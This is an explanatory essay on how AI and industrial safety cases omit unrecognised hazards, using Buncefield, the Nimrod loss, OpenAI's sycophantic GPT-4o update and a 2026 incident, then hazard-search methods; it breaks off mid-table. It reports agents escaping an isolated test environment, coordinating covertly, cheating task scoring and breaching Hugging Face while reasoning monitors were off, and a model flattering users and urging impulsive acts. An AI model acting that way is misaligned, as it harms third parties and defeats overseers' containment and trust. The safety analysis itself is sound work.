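# How developer safety cases miss hazards that staff have not yet recognised

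## What a safety case claims and where a hazard can drop out

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, as do armed forces for their aircraft. Developers of the most capable AI models began to adopt the method in about 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. The argument can deal only with dangers that somebody has named. If nobody on the team has thought of a way the system could do harm, the case has no step about it, the risk estimate leaves it out, and nothing in the document shows that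 either is missing.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including the system's version, users and safeguards. The objectives are the outcomes the system must achieve, such as keeping the probability of serious harm below some limit. The arguments are the reasons to believe the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, expert reviews, records of how staff looked for risks) supports those arguments. The burden of proof is on the developer, since the reader presumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Unlike a checklist, a safety case has to be about the outcome, because a developer can follow every step of a good procedure and still end up with a dangerous system.

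A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definition of risk from safety engineering, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The hazard log is a working list of identified hazards and the measures taken against each. Some risk usually remains after those measures, and a named person, the risk owner, either accepts it or spends more to reduce it.

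Two further terms concern the argument rather than the system. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument may be wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a testing tool that engineers validated against last year's version of a product. Even excellent validation would not show whether the tool copes with requirements that have changed since. A residual doubt is a defeater that the people writing the safety case have not resolved, but have recorded and knowingly accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards because engineers have to search for both and record what they find.

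### Where safety cases come from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. Regulations of 1992 require them offshore, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, and the railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. In each industry the regulator stopped prescribing designs and began to set goals, leaving the operator to argue that it had met them. The British Ministry of Defence also adopted the method, and most writers on AI now cite the definition in its Defence Standard 00-56. The method's record is mixed, and the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour the method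 but concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that it works.

AI developers came to safety cases through their safety frameworks, the company policies that list dangerous capabilities and say what the company will do when a model reaches them. A safety case has to explain why a model that stays below those thresholds is safe, which a framework alone does not do. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted two early signs of interest from developers. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its sketch of policies for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made a "safety case with red team validation" one of its levels of protection. (A red team is a group that tries to break the safeguards.) AISI began drafting safety cases the same year, but warned that nobody could yet write a full one for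 models much more advanced than those of the day.

### The argument, step by step

In an invented example, a developer updates a chat assistant, and its staff write a safety case for the new version. The 32 entries in their hazard log fall into two classes, wrong medical advice (class A) and leaked customer data (class B). The staff estimate a 2% chance that the first serious harm of the coming quarter will come from class A, a 1% chance that it will come from class B, and a 97% chance that the quarter will pass without serious harm. The estimated total risk of 3% is below the company's acceptance limit of 5%, so the update passes. Nobody has thought of a third class (class C), in which the assistant confirms users' false beliefs during long conversations.

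The top claim in the argument is that the updated assistant is safe enough for public use this quarter. No one can test a claim that broad, so the staff divide it into claims that the risks from wrong medical advice and from leaked data are each low enough. They divide these further, down to single log entries, such as a wrong dose for a child or a customer's address appearing in another customer's chat. They can get evidence on these entries by having doctors grade a sample of answers and testers spend a week trying to extract addresses. In a common notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, they can draw the whole argument as a tree with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. Each fork includes an argument for why the lower items are enough to establish the upper one.

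In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) build such a tree for the concern that a model might help people carry out cyberattacks. They divide overall safety into domains of risk and follow the cyber branch, which they split into conventional and novel attacks. They then divide the conventional attacks into "risk models", each a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. For each risk model they choose test tasks that stand in for the real attack, and they put the AI model's scores on those tasks at the bottom of the tree.

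*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires anyone who breaks a claim into subclaims to add a side-claim explaining why the subclaims suffice, unless they logically imply the claim. This side-claim is easy to leave out of the diagram. When the subclaims cover a list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby say the side-claim must establish that the list is complete and that safety carries over from the individual items to the whole. In the assistant example, a sum establishes the second point, since 2% and 1% make 3%, which is under 5%, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

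### The completeness claim

The completeness claim is the claim, often unstated, that the hazard log contains every hazard that matters. Write L for the set of hazards on the log and H for the set of hazards that matter for this system in this use. The developer's evidence supports a statement about L:

every hazard in L is under control.

The top claim requires a statement about H:

every hazard in H is under control.

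The step from the evidence to the conclusion is valid only if every hazard in H is also in L. If one is missing from L, the evidence can be true while the conclusion is false. Class C is in H but not in L, so the assistant may be unsafe even if all 32 entries are under control, every test was run honestly and every number is correct.

The risk estimate contains the same premise. The figures 2, 1 and 97 add up to 100, so the estimate assigns nothing to harm from any other source. The three percentage points already counted are two below the limit, so if class C adds more than two, the developer has approved an update that fails the developer's own test.

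It is tempting to think that good results on the 32 entries lend the log as a whole some credit. They lend it very little, and a measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for weighing evidence shows why. For a claim c and evidence e it is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)],

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A value near zero means that the evidence cannot tell the claim from its negation. (Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements of high and low to exact figures, but invented figures make the point faster.) Let e be a clean pass on the medical tests. If the medical hazards are under control, a pass has a probability of, say, 0.9; if they are not, 0.2. The measure comes to 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64, which is respectable support for the claim that the medical hazards are under control. Now take the claim that the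 log is complete. If it is complete, a pass has a probability of 0.9. If class C is missing from it, a pass still has a probability of 0.9, because medical tests do not touch the assistant's habit of agreeing with deluded users. The measure is zero, and a thousand more medical tests would leave it there.

A team's careful handling of 32 hazards may be slight evidence that it also searched carefully for hazards, but evidence about the search itself would be better. A trial in which staff recorded harm of every kind would also bear on completeness, provided they recognised that confirming a delusion is harmful. The draft case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes capability tests and a separate report on how the developer identified risks, with its method and an outside check. Of these, only the report bears on the completeness claim.

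Published templates treat the claim unevenly. Goemans and colleagues, who are more explicit about it than most, attach a side-claim to each fork of their tree. They expect developers to support the division into risk domains with outside assessments and standard hazard analyses, and they ask for third parties to validate the choice of risk models. Lower down, they mark two side-claims as assumptions without evidence: that the safety case's authors have found every relevant aspect of the test tasks, and that they have found every key reason why a test might understate what the model can do.

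Goemans and colleagues also divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel, which covers every possible attack. But the division is complete only by definition, because "novel" means any attack nobody has described yet, and nobody can test a model against such an attack. For novel attacks, they therefore rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the system offline. They admit that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that a company will be reluctant to withdraw a product. Feakins and colleagues object that this branch of the case goes straight from claim to evidence with no argument in between. The developer of the assistant could likewise add a class called "everything else" to its log. The classes would then be complete, but the staff would still need to give readers a reason to believe that "everything else" is small.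 Goemans and colleagues suggest that this kind of uncertainty may be the core challenge for safety cases in frontier AI.

Recording the gap as a residual doubt solves only part of the problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists untreated hazards among the typical sources of doubt, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a placeholder, "something missing here", in an unfinished case to remind everyone that a step lacks support. A team can write "the log may be incomplete" and sign it, but it cannot assess class C and accept it, because it has not thought of class C. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if investigators can neither refute nor confirm a defeater, the claim it attacks remains unsupported. The completeness claim will often remain unsupported for this reason. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and hold that a case stops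 being justified where there may be doubts that its authors do not know of. Applied strictly, that standard would fail every safety case for a general-purpose assistant, and it probably works better as a reason to keep searching than as a rule for release.

Safety arguments depend more on this claim in AI than in older industries. Feakins and colleagues complain that much of the AI literature presents a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. Aircraft engineers instead point to design decisions that lower the chance of harm, with testing as one step among many. If the main reason to believe a system is safe is that a search found no further problems, the whole argument depends on how good the search was.

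### Four ways a hazard can be absent

A hazard can be missing from the log for quite different reasons, so a reviewer who finds that class C is not on it cannot tell from that alone why it is missing.

The hazard may be unknown to everyone. For example, the behaviour might appear only in conversations longer than anyone has tested, so no user has complained and no researcher has written about it. Interviews and reading will not reveal such a hazard, so someone has to study the assistant itself or watch it in use.

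A hazard can also be missing from the log because only people outside the authoring team know about it. A support worker may have read letters from worried relatives, or a university group may have described the same behaviour in a rival product, without the information reaching the log. Goemans and colleagues mention a similar case in security. Governments may keep methods of attack secret, so officials can know of a risk model that the people writing the safety case have no way to learn about. The paper suggests working with the national cybersecurity authority.

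The team may also have considered the hazard and dismissed it. Suppose someone raised the hazard of false beliefs at a meeting, and the group decided that too few users talk to the assistant for long enough for it to matter. That judgement may be bad, but a reviewer can challenge it if the minutes record the reason.

Finally, the team may have ruled the hazard out of scope. Many AI safety cases deal only with catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues discuss one influential definition of catastrophic harm that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Such a threshold excludes the psychological harm that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can do to a single person. Class C is a harm of this kind. Leaving it to another document is legitimate, as long as that document exists and nobody takes the narrow case as an assessment of the whole product.

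An unrecognised hazard, in the strict sense, is one that the people who write and approve the safety case have not considered, even if outsiders know of it. A hazard that the team dismissed or ruled out of scope does not count, because the team did consider it, and any mistake lay in the judgement or in where the team set the scope. A stricter review of dismissals won't find hazards that the team never considered. Finding those takes a better search, which in turn won't correct a bad dismissal.

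The categories overlap. A broad scope limit such as "catastrophic harm only" also excludes hazards that nobody had considered when setting it, and those hazards remain unrecognised even if their exclusion later looks deliberate. If nobody writes down a dismissal, knowledge of it is lost when the people at the meeting leave, and their successors are as unaware of the hazard as if no one had raised it. All of these cases look the same in the log because each hazard is simply missing, which is a good reason to record dismissals and exclusions next to the hazards the team accepted.

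### Practice in late 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It offers a first set of guidelines and calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. This comes close to admitting that a safety case may be incomplete, since a new kind of behaviour can bring a new kind of hazard. By November 18, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared, the company had introduced safety cases into its process and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

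Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published comparable arguments about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, sets out its argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. "Unknown" here means undetected. Staff already recognise misalignment as a hazard and can test for it, even if they cannot be sure of catching it, so the claim does not cover kinds of hazard nobody has thought of. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", comes closer to covering them. Threat modelling means setting out how a model could come to cause harm. The report gives Claim 7 about two pages and Claim 3 twelve, but stating completeness as a separate claim at least makes it easier for critics to assess. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part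 of the report for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version.

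## Four safety arguments that left out a hazard

Nobody can yet say what the safety arguments that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 leave out. Older arguments are easier to judge because failures followed and were investigated. The Buncefield fuel depot and a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft each had a formal safety case. OpenAI published no safety case for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o or for the security tests it ran in July 2026, so readers have to infer those arguments from what it tested and what it relied on.

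### Buncefield, 2005

Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at Buncefield, a depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London. The systems meant to stop the tank overfilling failed, and petrol spilled from the vents in its roof. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a low cloud of heavy vapour spread about 250 metres in every direction and then exploded. The fires burned for several days. CMS's *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report* reports that 43 people were injured.

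Seveso II, a European directive on major accidents, required such sites to have a safety case. Planners assumed that the worst possible accident at a petrol depot was a large fire in a pool of spilled fuel. *Atypical major hazard scenarios and their inclusion in risk analysis* (Salzano, 2010) lists Buncefield and the 2001 explosion at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse as accidents that the sites' own safety cases had not considered. The tank at Buncefield had equipment to prevent overfilling, so somebody had foreseen that hazard, but the safety case did not trace an overflow through to an explosion. This kind of gap is easy to miss in a hazard log, because a reviewer who looks for "tank overfills" will find the entry and may not ask whether the consequence written beside it is the worst one.

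The official investigators also believed at first that the event was unprecedented, which was the common view of British industry and its experts. Lord Newton, who chaired the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, recalled this in its *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, published in August 2007. The Board soon learned that other incidents with large, unconfined clouds of petrol vapour had happened elsewhere. Experts also tried to explain the force of the blast as a deflagration (a flame travelling slower than sound), as a detonation (faster than sound) and as a mixture of the two. According to *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*, a report from HSE, the British safety regulator, they could not find a single scenario that fitted. A diligent author in 2004 could have learned that such clouds were dangerous, but probably not how violent this one would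 be.

Researchers have used Buncefield and Toulouse as examples of "atypical scenarios", which *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri and colleagues, 2012) defines as scenarios that ordinary risk assessment does not treat as credible because they depart from normal expectations. The paper traces Buncefield to a series of failures at different levels of risk management rather than to one freak event. *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* (Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues, 2012) faults hazard identification for failing to capture either accident. *Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios* gives three reasons for such failures: analysts underestimate the risk of unusual scenarios, do not know about related events such as early warnings, and use techniques that do not lead them to the scenario.

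The term "atypical" is useful but imprecise. Some definitions also include scenarios that analysts deliberately left out without a proper, open assessment, which groups hazards nobody thought of with hazards somebody dismissed. Whether a scenario is atypical also depends on what experts expect, so a vapour cloud explosion at a petrol depot was no longer atypical after Buncefield.

The Board made 78 recommendations, ten of them on protection against overfilling, and the industry wrote new standards for fuel storage. HSE's later *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents*, produced with American regulators, found that a high proportion of large explosions of this type happen in little or no wind. Still air lets a cloud build up where a breeze would thin it out. Later safety cases can therefore cover the still conditions in which these explosions often happen, as well as the explosions themselves.

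### Nimrod XV230, 2006

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that an exposed hot pipe ignited. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who knew aviation law well, had led the government's review of the loss. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

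Unlike the explosion at Buncefield, this hazard was in the safety case. Entry H73 in the hazard log was a catastrophic fire at the hot duct. According to the Review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. The claim that the log was complete held for this hazard, but the claim that every hazard on the log was under control was false. A better search for hazards would have changed nothing, because H73 was already on the log.

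London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* traces the neglect to a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork. A long record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet makes 30,000 flights (an invented figure) without a certain kind of fire, a standard rule of thumb gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the fire rate of 3 divided by 30,000, or one fire in 10,000 flights. Even that limit applies only while the aircraft and the way crews use it stay the same.

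Haddon-Cave saw a similarity to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, before which staff had recorded strong signs of trouble and then explained them away. In her study of the earlier Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan had coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the same habit, in which engineers see a fault, nothing terrible happens, and they come to accept it.

The Review made 90 recommendations, and in 2010 the Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, called the loss "an accident waiting to happen" and traced its deeper causes to organisation and management. That diagnosis fits a hazard that people had written down and then neglected, but it would be a less complete explanation of Buncefield, where the industry's experts did not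 believe such an explosion was possible.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. This behaviour was close to the invented assistant's class C, confirming false beliefs. By Sunday 27 April the staff watching early use saw that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

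OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review before launch. Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". A small share of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on measures such as thumbs up and thumbs down, and the results looked good.

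No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the launch review. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. During the hands-on testing, nobody flagged sycophancy by name, but some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than these impressions, which it called the wrong decision in its post-mortem.

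Users in the trial preferred the update, which was evidence against the claim that it was no more sycophantic than the old version. People often like agreement, so they were more likely to prefer the update if it was more sycophantic. Suppose the probability of that preference is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure is then −0.3/1.3, or about −0.23, which makes the preference mild evidence against the claim. OpenAI concedes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It had also added a training reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, which it believes helped to weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The same liking for agreement could therefore make the model more sycophantic in training and make the result look like a success in the trial.

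Each change in the update had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes might have made the model more flattering in combination, so reviewing them one by one would not have revealed the effect. The company also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. Flattery does more damage in that kind of advice than in help with a spreadsheet.

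OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a release even without firm measurements. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. The sycophancy tests address the hazard OpenAI had just found. Giving more weight to testers' impressions could also help catch the next hazard, since a tester can notice something odd before anyone has a name for it.

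### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release could find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full ability, staff ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents (copies of the models working on their own tasks) got out of that environment, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

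Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on the questions. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own handling of the matter. The evidence about who knew what before July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

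The implicit safety argument was that dangerous tests were acceptable because the environment would contain them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists the risks the company's controls addressed, including uncontrolled outbound traffic and poor visibility of what a model was doing on the network. So the company had recognised the hazard that a model might reach the internet. The argument also rested on assumptions that the controls did not test.

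One safety argument relied on agents on separate tasks staying separate. OpenAI intended this, but the agents shared a service that, as Wijk and colleagues understood it, nobody had specifically designed to keep its users apart. The controls would then have to withstand a large group of agents pooling their discoveries, which is much harder than withstanding a single agent.

Another assumption was that the agents could solve their tasks. An agent with a solvable task can succeed by doing what the testers want, but 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The evaluation's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of its targets might be impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents that could not succeed by honest means looked for ways to cheat the scoring,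 and Wijk and colleagues concluded that this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal use and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitors did not run on these evaluations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment itself, but it could not learn from those tests whether agents would work together to get out, or whether a fifth of the tasks could be done at all.

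Some staff had already seen parts of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board during an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, another alert led to a formal security incident. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. Their teams repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

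Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to the break-in. OpenAI then searched its old training records and found that serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. Apparently nobody had searched the records for that pattern before.

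OpenAI shut the research model down and paused some training for two weeks. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reward-based training. The monitoring is estimated to use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI has also written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. Most of these measures would help prevent a repeat. The plan also includes audits for kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests miss, and these audits are more directly relevant to hazards that nobody has recognised.

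### Sorting the cases

Two of the four episodes involve more than one gap, so it makes more sense to sort the gaps than the episodes.

| Episode | Gap | Kind of absence |
|---|---|---|
| Buncefield | Explosion of a petrol vapour cloud after an overflow | Known elsewhere, but missing from the safety case |
| Buncefield | How violent such an explosion could be | Apparently unknown to everyone |
| Nimrod | Proper assessment of the fire at the hot duct | None: the hazard was on the log |
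| GPT-4o | Launch test for sycophancy | Known inside the company; unclear whether those approving the launch had considered it |
| Hugging Face | Cooperation between agents on separate tasks | Known to an internal team, but not to the leaders of the July response |
| Hugging Face | Danger of the activity seen on 27 June | Considered and dismissed |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring of models' reasoning during evaluations | Outside the scope of the monitoring |

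GPT-4o is the hardest case to classify because OpenAI's post-mortem does not identify who took part in the earlier discussions of sycophancy. If the people who approved the launch took part, they had recognised the hazard and failed to test for it. If they did not, the hazard was unrecognised in the strict sense, even though colleagues were studying it. The testers they overruled had told them only that the model felt slightly off, so overruling them did not amount to dismissing sycophancy.

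In all three episodes with a real omission, somebody outside the group making the decision had relevant knowledge. Reading foreign accident reports might have helped at Buncefield, and asking colleagues might have helped at OpenAI. Running the existing tests more times probably wouldn't have helped in either place. But the way inquiries work partly explains this pattern. After an explosion, investigators search records worldwide for precedents and know what to look for, so they often find somebody who knew about the hazard.

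Four failures also can't show how often safety cases omit hazards. If British industry generally believed that a petrol vapour cloud would not explode in this way, other depots' safety cases probably had the same gap. Suppose 50 depots had safety cases that left out the explosion, and one depot blew up. A list of accidents would include that depot's safety case and miss the other 49. It would also miss every safety case whose writers found a hazard in time and prevented an accident. Estimating the rate requires studies that compare the hazards a search found with a fuller list, whether or not an accident followed.

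Hindsight bias also distorts judgments of these cases. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who know how a story ended rate that ending as more likely than people who don't. The testers' remark about GPT-4o now reads like a warning, but OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt the same about harmless updates. Suppose testers find one update in four slightly off, and one in 40 turns out badly. Then at most one such remark in ten comes before real trouble. A company that ignored every remark would usually avoid trouble, but might still be wrong to ignore them if the rare bad update did enough harm.

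OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August 2026 show how unsettled such judgements are. The technical report concludes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have". OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the result is a poor guide to how well they would detect a different kind. The decision of 27 June is stronger evidence of a missed chance, because the responders had already found the message board when they made their choice, and nobody yet knew how the episode would end.

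## Searching for hazards: the methods and what each can bring up

Engineers in older industries search for hazards by following procedures in which a team answers a series of questions, some of which lead to hazards nobody had in mind at the start. The questions may be about the system's parts, its intended functions, the people and programs that control it, or how it behaves when someone tries it out. But each procedure starts from a description of the system, so the team is unlikely to find a hazard that involves something the description leaves out, however many questions it answers.

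### Checklists and workshops

The easiest way to search for hazards is to read a list of those other people have met and ask whether each could happen here. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, name several such lists for AI, including the AI Risk Repository and the OWASP Top 10, as well as databases of past incidents. A team can use a list to learn about hazards already known elsewhere, which would have helped at Buncefield. Lists are less help with new hazards, and Ziosi and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that a long catalogue can give a misleading sense of completeness. The incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent events that drew public attention.

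Workshops add group discussion to the list. In a hazard identification workshop (HAZID), usually held early in a project, specialists brainstorm about hazards, their possible causes and consequences, and existing controls. In the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), the leader also turns a set of prompts, such as "timing" and "amount", into "what if" questions for the group.

A workshop might take eight people one day. Most new ideas come when one participant's remark prompts another's, so the result depends heavily on who is there. In the invented example of the chat assistant, engineers, a lawyer and a doctor would probably name the two classes already on the log, wrong medical advice (class A) and leaked customer data (class B). A psychiatrist, or a support worker who had read letters from worried relatives, might name class C, confirming users' false beliefs, within minutes. But if nobody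 in the room and no author of a list has come across anything like class C, a workshop is unlikely to identify it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, the causes of each failure, its effect on the rest of the system and the controls already in place. The assistant's parts might include the language model, a database of customer records, a filter that blocks dangerous medical answers and the chat window. The filter can stop working. The database can return the wrong customer's record, a route to class B that a brainstorming group might overlook.

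The method assumes that a system is safe as long as every part does its job. Slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, give a counterexample. A spacecraft's landing software was meant to cut the engines once sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and engineers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. No part had broken, and the software had met its requirements, which did not mention the false signals.

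Class C is a hazard of the same type. The model writes warm, fluent replies, as its developers trained it to, and the filter correctly lets them through because they contain no medical advice. An analyst could list "agrees with a false statement" as a failure of the model, but only after thinking of the hazard.

Interactions between parts also take a lot of work to cover. If the assistant has 40 parts with five failure modes each, listing every failure takes 200 rows, which is tedious but feasible. Listing every pair of failures in different parts would take another 19,500 rows, because there are 780 pairs of parts and 25 combinations of failures for each pair. Analysts using FMEA therefore normally consider failures one at a time. This is one reason Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) chose not to use FMEA in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analysed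 the use of AI coding agents inside a developer.

### Hazard and operability study

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides a process into sections and states what each section should do, which is called its design intent. The team then combines every element of the intent with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "late", "as well as" and "other than". In a chemical plant, combining "more" with "flow" gives "more flow than intended", and the team discusses what could cause that, what would follow and what would prevent it. Working through the guide words can lead the team to consider a deviation that none of them has ever seen.

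For the assistant, the team might write this intent: "Answer each message promptly, with accurate information, in a supportive tone, using only that customer's records." Some of the resulting deviations look like this:

| Element of the intent | Guide word | Deviation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Other than | The assistant gives a wrong dose | A |
| Accurate information | Less | The assistant leaves out a warning about mixing two drugs | A |
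| That customer's records | As well as | The reply includes another customer's address | B |
| Promptly | Late | The reply to someone in an emergency comes too late | None of the three |
| Supportive tone | Less | The assistant sounds cold to a distressed user | None of the three |
| Supportive tone | More | The assistant supports users whatever they believe | C |

Class C appears in the last row, along with two other hazards that were not on the log. It appears because whoever wrote the intent happened to include "in a supportive tone". Without those words, the team would have to find it under "other than accurate information". That phrase could cover agreeing with a delusion, but people who have just spent an hour on doses will probably take it to mean another factual error. The intent also doesn't state how long a conversation should last, so the table has no row for "longer than intended",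 and the team could easily miss that the danger grows as a conversation gets longer.

The study takes much more time than a workshop. With 20 functions, four elements in each and seven guide words, the team must consider 560 combinations. At five minutes each, that takes about 47 hours, or about 280 person-hours for a team of six.

A HAZOP also needs a design intent clear enough for people to recognise departures from it. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use the method because it assumes clearly defined sections with a clear design intent. The intent of a general-purpose assistant is roughly to help with whatever comes up, which leaves little to deviate from. A HAZOP also assumes that the intent itself is safe. If the designers had written "make users feel that the assistant is on their side", an assistant that sided with a deluded user would be working as intended, so applying the guide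 words would not reveal the hazard.

### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson on accidents in which every component worked as designed. It treats safety as a problem of control. People, programs and organisations give commands and receive feedback, and an accident can happen because a command was wrong, late or missing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps:

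1. The stakeholders name the losses they will not accept, such as death, injury or the leak of sensitive information. The analysts then list the hazards, meaning states of the system that would lead to one of those losses in the worst-case environment.
2. The analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands (control actions) going down and the feedback coming up.
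3. For each control action, they ask when it would cause a hazard: if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about or how a sound command could fail to take effect.

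Suppose the assistant's staff start with two losses, physical injury to a user and exposure of private data. In their diagram, a release manager can approve or withdraw updates and receives test results, ratings from a user trial and any complaints the support desk passes on. The staff then ask the four questions about the control action "the release manager approves the update".

| Question | Unsafe control action | Does class C come up? |
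|---|---|---|
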